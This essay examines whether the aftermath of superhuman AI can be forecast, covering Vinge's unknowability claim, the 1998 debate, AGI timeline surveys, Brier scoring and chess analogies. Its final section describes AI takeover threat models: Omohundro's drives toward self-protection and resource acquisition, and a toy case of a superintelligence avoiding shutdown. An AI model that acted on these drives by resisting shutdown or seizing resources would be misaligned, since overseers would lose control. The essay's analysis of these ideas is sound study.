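# Forecasting what follows superhuman technology: whether it can be predicted, and how bets, markets and experts do

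## The transition, its possible outcomes, and how a forecast is judged

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human, either a machine or a human mind enhanced by technology, appears and begins to drive change. Since the 1960s, writers have predicted when this will happen or what the world will be like afterwards. The dates get most of the attention, but the aftermath would matter more to people living through it, and predictions about it are much harder to check.

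### Three claims under one name

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

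In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's argument and called the event the singularity, the name still used today. He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, he wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

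Nothing has to become infinite in a technological singularity, although the word suggests mathematics, where a quantity can become infinite at a singularity. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* collects nine meanings of the term from the literature. Infinite progress is one of them, but he found few people, if any, who think it plausible.

A distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 1998 clears up much of the confusion. It comes from a set of comments on Vinge's idea by Brin and others. Bostrom noticed that people used "the singularity" for at least three different claims:

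- Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: somebody creates artificial intelligence beyond the human level.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Bostrom expected mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble almost anything molecule by molecule, to make progress very fast even without superintelligence. He did not think a singularity would follow in that case, because the design problems would still be huge. He also asked whether, if the first two claims came true and Unpredictability failed, we should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but the choice matters to anyone who wants to forecast the aftermath,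 because a definition that includes Unpredictability rules out forecasting from the start. Defining the singularity as superintelligence alone is safer, and it means that Vinge's claim of unknowability has to be argued for.

### The date and the aftermath

A timing forecast is about when superhuman technology will arrive, while an outcome forecast is about what the world will be like afterwards, such as whether humans will survive, prosper or keep control.

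Vinge predicted a window for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but he thought it could lead to either the physical extinction of the human race or a golden age with something close to immortality. Even if it arrived in 2029, within his window, a reader of his essay would not know which to expect. He compared the situation to starting an avalanche, which people can do in different ways without knowing which nudge is the right one.

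A more recent forecast by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has the same gap. The revised forecast put superintelligence at 2034 but included no guess about when AI might destroy humanity, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

The date superintelligence arrives settles little about the outcome because, on Bostrom's account, the outcome depends on what the superintelligence values. Its technology would let it make the world conform to those values. The date matters indirectly, since it affects who builds the superintelligence and how long everyone else has to prepare. A good timing forecast can therefore shift the odds of an outcome without determining it.

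The outcomes that people forecast fall roughly into four groups: extinction, loss of human control, broad prosperity, and little change. Loss of control means that people survive but no longer decide what happens. Vinge doubted that an ultraintelligent machine would be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Some people who forecast little change expect superhuman intelligence to arrive and leave ordinary life mostly as it was, while others expect it not to arrive at all. Vinge sketched a world of the second kind, in which hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s, nothing ever "wakes up", and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress.

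The groups overlap. One of Vinge's best cases is a world in which superhuman minds treat unaltered humans kindly and perhaps let them seem to be the masters. A forecaster could classify that world as prosperity or as loss of control, so anyone who asks for a probability of either has to specify beforehand how to classify it.

### How far apart the dates are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, 2050 as the median year. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier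 forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. In August, the AI Futures Project forecast a much earlier date for a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group calculates that the automated coder will arrive in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in early 2028 at 60% of that pace. One of its forecasters gives a 60% chance that it will arrive by January 2030.

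Part of the gap arises because the forecasts cover different events and rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated coder rather than AGI, and assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The Institute's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. A rough multiplication (half of 80%) gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which puts the panel's even-odds date somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The forecasters still disagree after these corrections, and individual forecasts also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told one interviewer in December 2025 that AGI could be five to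 ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported.

Recent forecasting results give some support to the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also appears to have underestimated progress on one measure, the length of software task that an AI completes with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had reached 3.1 hours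 by 8 May, before the survey closed. However, underestimating 18 months of progress in capability does not show that a forecaster is wrong about 2050, and it is no evidence about what happens to people after the transition.

### Settling a forecast

Someone must decide whether a forecast came true before anyone can score it. This decision is called settlement, and it follows rules that the forecaster stated in advance. Many forecasts about AI have no such rules. For example, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, relayed experts' view that superintelligent AI "may" arrive as soon as 2027. That statement would not be wrong even if 2027 passed without superintelligence.

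Dropping "may" from a forecast does not help much if the event is undefined. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition of AGI, which is odd because the report's grading is otherwise rather strict. The report required every condition in a prediction to hold, and it counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

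Whether a forecast of "AGI 2027" is judged correct could depend on how the reader defines AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers in a small online survey from October 2026 said AGI already exists, taking it to mean a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Under the Institute's stricter definition, the median expert forecast is 2050.

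The Institute lets the panel's majority decide, which gives a clear answer but makes the question partly about what panelists will say. Conditional forecasts are hard to judge for a different reason. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that no government slows AI development, so if one does, the dates will be neither right nor wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

Good gave better than even odds that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by 2000, and none did. That alone does not make his probability a bad one, because events given a 60% chance should fail to happen about four times in ten. Probabilities can be tested only across many forecasts.

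A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

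In this example, three people forecast the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Events of the kind in question have happened 40% of the time in the past, which is the base rate. Four of the ten events happen this time, matching the base rate, with three among questions 1 to 5 and one among questions 6 to 10.

| Forecaster | Questions 1–5 (three happen) | Questions 6–10 (one happens) | Brier score |
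|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% each | 40% each | 0.24 |
| Ben | 60% each | 20% each | 0.20 |
| Cleo | 100% each | 0% each | 0.30 |

Ann forecasts the base rate of 40% every time. She scores 0.6² = 0.36 on each of the four events that happened and 0.4² = 0.16 on each of the six that didn't, for an average of 0.24. Her calibration is perfect, since exactly 40% of the events she rated at 40% happened, but her forecasts don't indicate which ones would. That might be enough for an insurer who cares only about the total. Someone who must act on question 3 learns nothing from Ann beyond the historical average.

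Ben's calibration is just as good: three of the five events he put at 60% happened, as did one of the five he put at 20%. He also separates the likelier events from the less likely. Cleo separates them exactly as Ben does, but she is so overconfident that she scores worse than Ann.

The arithmetic splits neatly:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all three forecasters. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the base rate and how often the event happened in each group of equal forecasts. Ann has only one group, so hers is zero. Ben and Cleo both get (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and how often the event happened in its group. It is zero for Ann and Ben, and (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 =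 0.10 for Cleo.

Because the uncertainty term depends on the questions, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. If only one event in ten happened, Ann could forecast 10% for every event and score 0.09 without any insight. Comparing scores on a shared leaderboard is fairer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard as of October 2025.

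Even Ann's modest method needs past cases to count, and there are hardly any for the aftermath of superhuman intelligence. Asked what would happen in the days or months after the event, Vinge said he had only analogies to offer, and he chose the rise of humankind. That is a single case, and it may not have gone well for other animals.

### What a long horizon adds

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning whether it was right. For outcomes of the singularity, the horizon is long and very few cases ever settle. If one forecaster gives human extinction a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives. Their squared errors would then be 0.01 and 0.0001, but a single result is almost no help in choosing between them. There will probably be only one transition, and it would take 29 independent transitions without an extinction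 to make a 10% chance per transition implausible (0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 5%).

Forecasters also get feedback too late to learn from it. A weather forecaster can check a prediction the next day and adjust, but the Institute's AGI question stays open until 2100, when few of today's panelists will be alive. The AI Futures Project partly solves this for forecasts of dates by writing down a detailed trajectory, comparing it with events, and speeding up or slowing down the rest accordingly. By its own grading, events have moved at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This works because a timing forecast has milestones along the way. It is less clear what the milestones would be for a question like whether humans keep control, since a world heading for either answer might look much the same until late.

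Finally, the transition may change the rules that people relied on when they made a forecast and planned how to settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute partly guards against this by fixing its benchmark at the performance of human professionals in 2025. However, its cost limit refers to the price of equivalent human labour, which may not exist in an economy where hardly anybody hires humans for such work. Settling the forecast also requires a panel that still exists to vote. A forecaster's record may become less informative too, since excellent calibration on elections and oil prices, earned while humans made the decisions, may not carry over to a world where something else makes them.

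## The claim that nothing can be known beyond superhuman intelligence

Vinge's claim that no one can know what follows superhuman intelligence is the most direct objection to forecasting outcomes. If he is right, no method will predict them well. His claim doesn't rule out forecasts of when superhuman intelligence will arrive, and he made one himself.

### How Vinge reached the wall

Vinge, a science fiction writer himself, reported in his 1993 essay that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology will do, "felt an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their incomprehensible beings millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now put those beings in the near future. It is hard to plot a novel around characters whose thoughts the author can't imagine.

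Vinge never set the argument out formally. Pieced together from the essay and a later interview, it goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will produce minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will drive further progress, so the state of the world will depend on what they think and want.
3. They will differ from human minds in kind, and not only in speed.
4. A mind cannot understand another mind that is so far above it in kind.
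5. Nobody can know what a world will be like if it depends on thoughts that nobody can understand.

Vinge distinguished two sorts of superhuman mind, and only the second supports the claim that nothing can be known about what follows. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters, so that one of their days lasts about 2,700 years for him. He would surely find a way out, but we would still have a fair idea of what he wanted, because he would still think like a person. "Strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind, not only a faster one. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever arrive at a human insight.

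Vinge used a comparison to support the premise that superhuman minds would be beyond us, which the futurist Max More reprints in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, somebody could explain to him in a day or two how the world works, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that past technical progress had left us in Twain's position, but that progress after the singularity would leave us in the goldfish's.

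The comparison concerns explanation after the fact, whereas a forecast has to come beforehand. Twain could have understood 1997, but he could not have predicted it. So a world can be understandable without being predictable, and it is at least an open question whether failing to understand one makes it unpredictable. The step from 4 to 5 needs its own argument, which Vinge did not supply in the essay.

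He also didn't stick to the conclusion that nothing can be known about the world after superhuman intelligence. The same essay describes that world in some detail, with extremely fast networks, minds that communicate at many different bandwidths, and selves that can merge, copy themselves, grow and shrink. If those guesses are reasonable, some things about that world can be known.

### Vinge's own forecast

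Vinge was much more definite about when superhuman intelligence would arrive. In the 1997 interview that More quotes, he moved the start of his 2005–2030 window to 2004 and left the end at 2030. Superhuman intelligence did not arrive before 2004, and as of October 2026 the window has a little over four years left.

The forecast will be hard to score even then, because Vinge said only that he would be "surprised" by a date outside the window, which is not a probability, and he gave no test for recognising superhuman intelligence. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) allowed for a singularity that happens without being recognisable. He also ranked his scenarios by likelihood. He put a very fast transition growing out of large networks of small computers first, and no singularity at all second, because programmers never learn to manage complexity.

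In 1998, Vinge offered a way to tell these two scenarios apart. He would bet on stagnation if people went on building large systems by deterministic software engineering. If the most powerful systems came to need non-deterministic, biological methods, and people described them in terms better suited to animals, the singularity was probably on its way. Today's large neural networks, which developers train on data rather than write line by line, fit the second description fairly well. This is a modest success for Vinge in forecasting the approach to the singularity, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can forecast what comes afterwards.

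### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a tighter argument for a related conclusion in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, because anyone who predicted tomorrow's discovery in full would have made it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

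Predicting the content of a future discovery is close to logically impossible. To predict the content of general relativity in 1900, a physicist would have had to write down its equations, and physics would then have had the theory in 1900.

However, this only rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance. A forecaster can correctly predict that somebody will build a better battery by 2035 without knowing its chemistry. Similarly, Good predicted that machines would design better machines, though he had no such design himself. Popper himself allowed for predictions, such as those economists make, about what will happen under stated conditions.

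Popper's argument also applies to every period of history, so it cannot show that prediction becomes impossible at one particular date. Twain's contemporaries could no more predict antibiotics than we can predict what superhuman minds may discover. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) made this point to a believer in the singularity in *Re*, a reply on a mailing list. Prediction always gets harder the further ahead one looks, so someone who believes it becomes impossible at a special time has to explain the extra difficulty at that time, not just repeat that prediction is hard.

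The best explanation Vinge could give is probably the speed of superhuman minds. Suppose, for illustration, that they made a century's worth of discoveries in a year. Forecasting the following year would then be about as hard as forecasting the next hundred years is now. This would be the ordinary difficulty of long-range forecasting over a shorter period, though it could look like an absolute limit on prediction. The explanation also depends on the minds actually being that fast, which could turn out to be wrong.

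### The replies of 1998

Hanson then organised a debate on Vinge's idea. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge responded to each, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list in September 1998. This group mostly accepted that human-level machines were possible, which Vinge was used to hearing denied. They objected most often to his claim that what follows superhuman intelligence is unknowable.

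Bostrom called this a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the post-singularity world is unobtainable, not just scarce. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not tell which present actions lead to better results.

This argument doesn't show that the claim is false. Steering may really be pointless, and our dislike of that conclusion is no evidence against it. But the argument is a problem for Vinge in particular, because his avalanche comparison assumes that some nudges are better than others, even if it is unclear which. If the strong claim is true, no amount of research could ever favour one nudge over another.

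Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison for assuming that every creature is helpless before one far more intelligent. Our theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Humans are general in this sense, but goldfish are not. A goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it can't understand anything abstract, so its failure tells us little about how a creature capable of abstraction would cope with a mind more intelligent than its own.

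Hanson added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does, and that researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He expected our view of the future to become gradually less certain the further ahead we look, as it always has. *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post on the list, pointed out that an absolute limit on prediction would require the big concepts needed to analyse superhuman minds to be beyond minds like ours. That could be true, but it is a large assumption, and the comparison with a goldfish is poor evidence for it.

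Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, went further than Hanson. He argued that many people can act as a universal computer, working through any computation given enough time and memory, so the gap between us and a superhuman mind would resemble the gap between an old computer and a new one. Something would be permanently out of our reach only if the gap were like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he saw no reason to expect another such gap above us.

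This argument is weak because it relies on having "enough time". A message on the same side of the debate, also headed *Re*, compared the human to an 8086, an Intel chip from the 1970s, trying to crack encryption keys that a far more advanced chip changes every day. The old chip might eventually get the answer, but by then it would be obsolete. This can fairly be called understanding, as it is in the message, but an answer that late is useless as a forecast. Hanson and Sullivan have a good case against the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible in principle, but a weaker one that anyone would comprehend them in time to predict what they do.

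Prediction may not need comprehension, however. Hal Finney used insects to explore this possibility in a post from the discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He granted that an insect understands nothing about people, since it probably understands nothing at all. Yet its built-in model of the world is often right about us, at the level of detail the insect needs. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive by living off us or alongside us. By analogy, we might draw simple and correct conclusions about superhuman minds while missing almost everything that goes on in them.

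Finney's argument makes clever use of Vinge's own comparison, but it slightly overstates the insects' ability to predict. Butterfly instincts evolved over an enormous number of generations, and the insects alive today descend from those whose instincts happened to work. No butterfly worked out in advance how humans would behave. The dodo's instincts suited an island without hunters, and they failed when sailors arrived. Finney shows that prediction without understanding is possible, but not that it is likely on the first encounter, which is when people would need it.

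Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, considered an event predictable if we have reason to think some possible futures more likely than others. Nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Clinton would beat Dole, but the available information made it very probable, so the result was predictable in this sense. Vinge's strong claim would then mean that we have no reason to think any future after the singularity more likely than any other. Nielsen found that ridiculous, since he thought we can at least rule out some possibilities that physics forbids.

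The strong claim is hard even to state in terms of probabilities. A person with no information might give 25% to each of the four groups of outcomes from the previous section: extinction, loss of control, prosperity and little change. But the same person, asked only whether humanity will survive, might by the same reasoning give extinction 50%. Total ignorance doesn't lead to a single forecast, because the numbers depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Mitchell Porter mocked the exercise on the list, announcing that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

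Nielsen's standard is also very low. A forecaster with a good reason to put the chance of extinction at 24% rather than 25% would meet it, but that difference isn't useful to anyone. Nielsen himself thought we could make progress on the constraints that superhuman machines would face, but he wasn't sure we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is most of what people want to know.

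He also pointed out that Vinge assumed superhuman machines would take over every area in which people care about being in charge. The machines might not want to, or might prefer some niche that humans don't occupy. Large parts of human life would then remain about as predictable as they are now, however baffling the machines were elsewhere.

### What Vinge kept

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in some general way. He still intuitively favoured the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

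He described a superhuman mind that would fit this view. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human brain, and the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no bigger. We would then meet something a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which came from vast amounts of processing below the level of awareness. Sullivan thought that companies already work this way. A chief executive with an ordinary human mind makes decisions based on more analysis than any one person could do. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet passengers can predict quite well that it will land at the airport on their tickets.

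Vinge did defend the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that follows will be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity*, another message to the list, Hanson (1998) said this mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine. Vinge differed from them in expecting a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

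The dispute then moved from knowledge to the speed of progress. Vinge expected progress to be fast because natural selection tests solutions in the real world, humans test them much faster in their heads, and computers, by analogy, will test them faster still. Hanson read this as saying that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain kept the same clock speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that there may be a threshold, with computers making little difference until they supply a large share of the world's thinking. A threshold would be consistent with Hanson's second observation, but it would also mean that the history up to 1998 can't settle the question. Hanson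 eventually gave up trying to get a more specific analysis from Vinge.

Vinge had another reason for preferring "singularity" to a milder word such as "horizon". A horizon recedes as a traveller walks towards it, but the traveller remains the same person. In a message collected by Finney and colleagues, Vinge doubted that people who pass through the singularity would remain the same. He compared them to a four-cell embryo that becomes a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that the description seems wrong. If minds can merge and divide, a question like "will humans survive?" may have no clear answer even for someone who sees everything that happens, in which case more knowledge would not help to settle a forecast about it.

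### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in the 1998 discussion as an enthusiast for the singularity. In one message, *Re* (Yudkowsky 1998), he complained that the debate came down either to the workings of a specific AI or to "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. He later made progress on this problem by distinguishing between predicting what a more intelligent agent will do and predicting what will result. The more capable an agent is, the less sure we can be of its exact actions, and the surer we can be that it will achieve its goals. He called this combination Vingean uncertainty. In one of his examples, a friend drives a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict the next turn but is confident that the car will reach the airport.

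Chess allows us to put numbers on this. The Elo system rates players by their past results. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Each 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

| Rating lead (D) | Expected score of the stronger player | Ratio of expected scores |
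|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The weaker player can calculate this score as well as anyone, and should expect to lose.

But she can't predict how she will lose. Suppose she can guess each of her opponent's moves with a probability of one half. If the guesses are independent, her chance of naming all the moves in a 40-move game is 0.5 to the power of 40, or about one in a trillion. Even if she guessed nine moves in ten, it would be only about 1.5%. There is also a limit to how good her guesses can get, by the same argument as Popper's. If she could name the stronger player's move in every position, she could play those moves herself and would no longer be the weaker player.

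The example is a clear counterexample to the last step of Vinge's argument. The weaker player can predict the result even though it depends on her opponent's thinking, which she doesn't understand. Her prediction gets better as the opponent gets stronger. One believer in unknowability told Hanson that a being whose actions we can predict would be no different from a wind-up toy, which overlooks cases like this one. A grandmaster is nothing like a wind-up toy, but we can safely predict that he will beat a beginner.

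### What the chess example assumes

Chess results are unusually easy to forecast because everybody knows what the players want. Without that knowledge, the forecast fails. Suppose the stronger player, rated 400 points higher, has secretly tossed a coin to decide whether to play to win or to lose. His expected score is 0.91 if he plays to win and about 0 if he plays to lose. For an observer who doesn't know how the coin landed, his expected score is the average, about 0.46. If he were 800 points stronger, the average would rise to just under 0.50, so a huge increase in ability would, if anything, make the result slightly closer to a coin toss.

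More generally, the probability of an outcome is a sum over the goals that the agent might have:

P(outcome) = Σ P(goal) × P(outcome given that goal)

Greater intelligence tends to push the last term towards 0 or 1, since a very capable agent gets the outcomes it wants and prevents the others, but it doesn't change the probabilities of the goals. In the limit, all our uncertainty about the outcome comes from uncertainty about what the agent wants. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't determine whether the future can be known. Someone who knew the agent's goal could be confident about part of the result, but without any knowledge of the goal, being certain of the agent's ability wouldn't help.

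Bostrom pointed out that we might know a superintelligence's values and still be unable to work out which physical arrangement would satisfy them best. We might also have no idea what it would be like to live in it. He accepted that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop us from predicting many aspects of their behaviour.

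Chess also has fixed rules, so a weaker player knows which moves a grandmaster could make even when she can't predict the choice. There is no complete list of possible moves in the wider world, so a superhuman agent could reach its goal by a route no human had considered, with side effects nobody had thought to forecast. Known physical laws limit its options, but much more loosely than the rules of chess limit a player's. Elo ratings also come from a record of earlier games, and nobody has such a record for a superhuman mind acting on the whole world. Finally, chess has only two players. If several superhuman agents wanted different things, a forecaster would need to know how they compare with each other, because knowing that they all surpass us would help little in predicting which of them prevails.

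These objections refute the strong claim that nothing about the aftermath can be known. Vinge gave no argument for it that he considered decisive, and the chess example shows that its central inference is invalid. His milder claim survives, and it can be stated more exactly than he stated it. We can't know in advance the particular discoveries and methods of minds that are much better than ours at finding them, and if those minds are fast, the part of the future that depends on such discoveries will begin soon after the minds appear. Whether we can know anything about the results is a separate question, which depends on what evidence we have about the goals of these minds, the limits on what they can do, and who could oppose them.

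## Forecasts from physical limits, competition and goals

A forecaster doesn't need the details of a technology if the forecast rests on something that holds regardless of them. A patent examiner, for example, can know that a perpetual-motion machine won't work without studying its drawings. In the debate over Vinge's claim, Finney (1998) suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might yield such forecasts. Other writers have based forecasts on the laws of physics, on what an agent needs for almost any goal, and on states of the world that would be hard to leave.

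### What physics and mathematics rule out

Nielsen, the physicist who objected to Vinge's strong claim in 1998, assumed only that superhuman machines must obey the same physical laws and mathematics as everyone else, so there are some things they will never do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has seen evidence of such signals, so Nielsen thought it very likely that even a machine that dominated the Earth could not send them.

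Another of his examples is quantum cloning. A quantum copier would take one particle in an unknown state and produce two particles in that state. Take any two possible states and let x be their overlap, a number that is 1 if the states are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. Two copies of the one and two copies of the other have an overlap of x². Quantum mechanics requires overlaps to stay constant as a system changes, so the copier would need

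x = x²

and only 0 and 1 satisfy this. A machine can therefore copy ordinary bits, which are perfectly distinguishable, but it can't copy an arbitrary unknown state. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, using physics from the 1920s. Nielsen took it as a sign that people can discover the limits of future technologies long before anyone can describe the technologies.

Computer science also sets limits. The problem known as Succinct Circuit Value is to work out the output of a network of logic gates from a short description of the network. A description that fits on a few pages can define more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe, and mathematicians have proved that no ordinary program can avoid an explosion in computing time in every case. Nielsen said that the proof also covers quantum computers, but that part is a widely accepted conjecture.

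Vinge once suggested that superhuman minds might attain any goal that humans can state and objectively measure, but he later accepted that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals are unattainable. He also warned that some barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions. A forecaster can allow for this by assigning a small probability to a loophole in known physics.

A more serious problem is that these limits rule out futures that hardly anyone was forecasting. Extinction, loss of human control, broad prosperity and little change are all compatible with the speed-of-light limit, the no-cloning theorem and the hardness of Succinct Circuit Value. Knowing every such limit would give no more reason to expect one of these outcomes over another.

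Physical limits become more informative when a forecaster adds an assumption about the minds involved. A signal needs at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human. A signal to Mars at its closest takes about three minutes, which would feel like nearly six years. A society of such minds would probably make most of its decisions locally to avoid these delays. This prediction is only as good as the assumed thinking speed, which the laws of physics don't determine.

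### What almost any goal requires

An observer can predict what a capable agent will do without knowing the agent's goal if the action would serve nearly every goal, so that agents with very different goals would all take it.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that such systems will try to improve themselves, clarify their goals, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

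Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, turned this into a general thesis he called instrumental convergence. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help with almost any final goal. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If orthogonality is true, we can infer almost nothing about an agent's final goal from its intelligence, but convergence would still let us predict part of what it does.

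The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which might turn the Earth into supercomputers to search for a proof. Its goal has nothing to do with the Earth, but the Earth is made of material it can use. Bostrom had already forecast in 1998 that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

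Gallow, a philosopher, asks what we can predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, if we know nothing about its intrinsic desires. A toy case shows how a forecast could still be possible. Suppose Sia must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to four outcomes, from which Sia can pick later. If every ranking of the five outcomes is equally likely, there is an 80% chance that Sia's favourite is behind the second door. If the first door stands for shutdown and the second for staying switched on, we can forecast an 80% chance that Sia will avoid shutdown without knowing anything about its desires.

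But the 80% depends on how we count outcomes. If we treat the four outcomes as minor variations on one, there are only two outcomes and the forecast drops to 50%. The toy case also assumes that Sia's desires are drawn at random, whereas real developers try to choose what their systems want. If they build a system that accepts shutdown, the share of all possible desires that would favour resistance is irrelevant. Omohundro's qualification allows for this, because his thesis is about what happens by default. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of whether developers will succeed in counteracting the drives.

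Some goals don't lead to these drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. These exceptions weaken the forecast only slightly. A machine that avoids using resources will not grow or gain much power, so the machines that shape the world would mostly have other goals.

A better objection is that something can be useful for almost every goal and still not be worth the effort or risk of getting it. Nearly everyone has a use for money, for example, but few people rob banks. Nielsen's doubt that superintelligent machines would want to take over everything fits this objection. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Vinge found the doubt reasonable and imagined superintelligences that prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data can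 move faster. But he worried that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might stay behind with humans. The thesis predicts that machines will take what humans have only if taking it would leave the machines better off than buying it or going elsewhere. That depends on how powerful they are compared with everyone who would resist.

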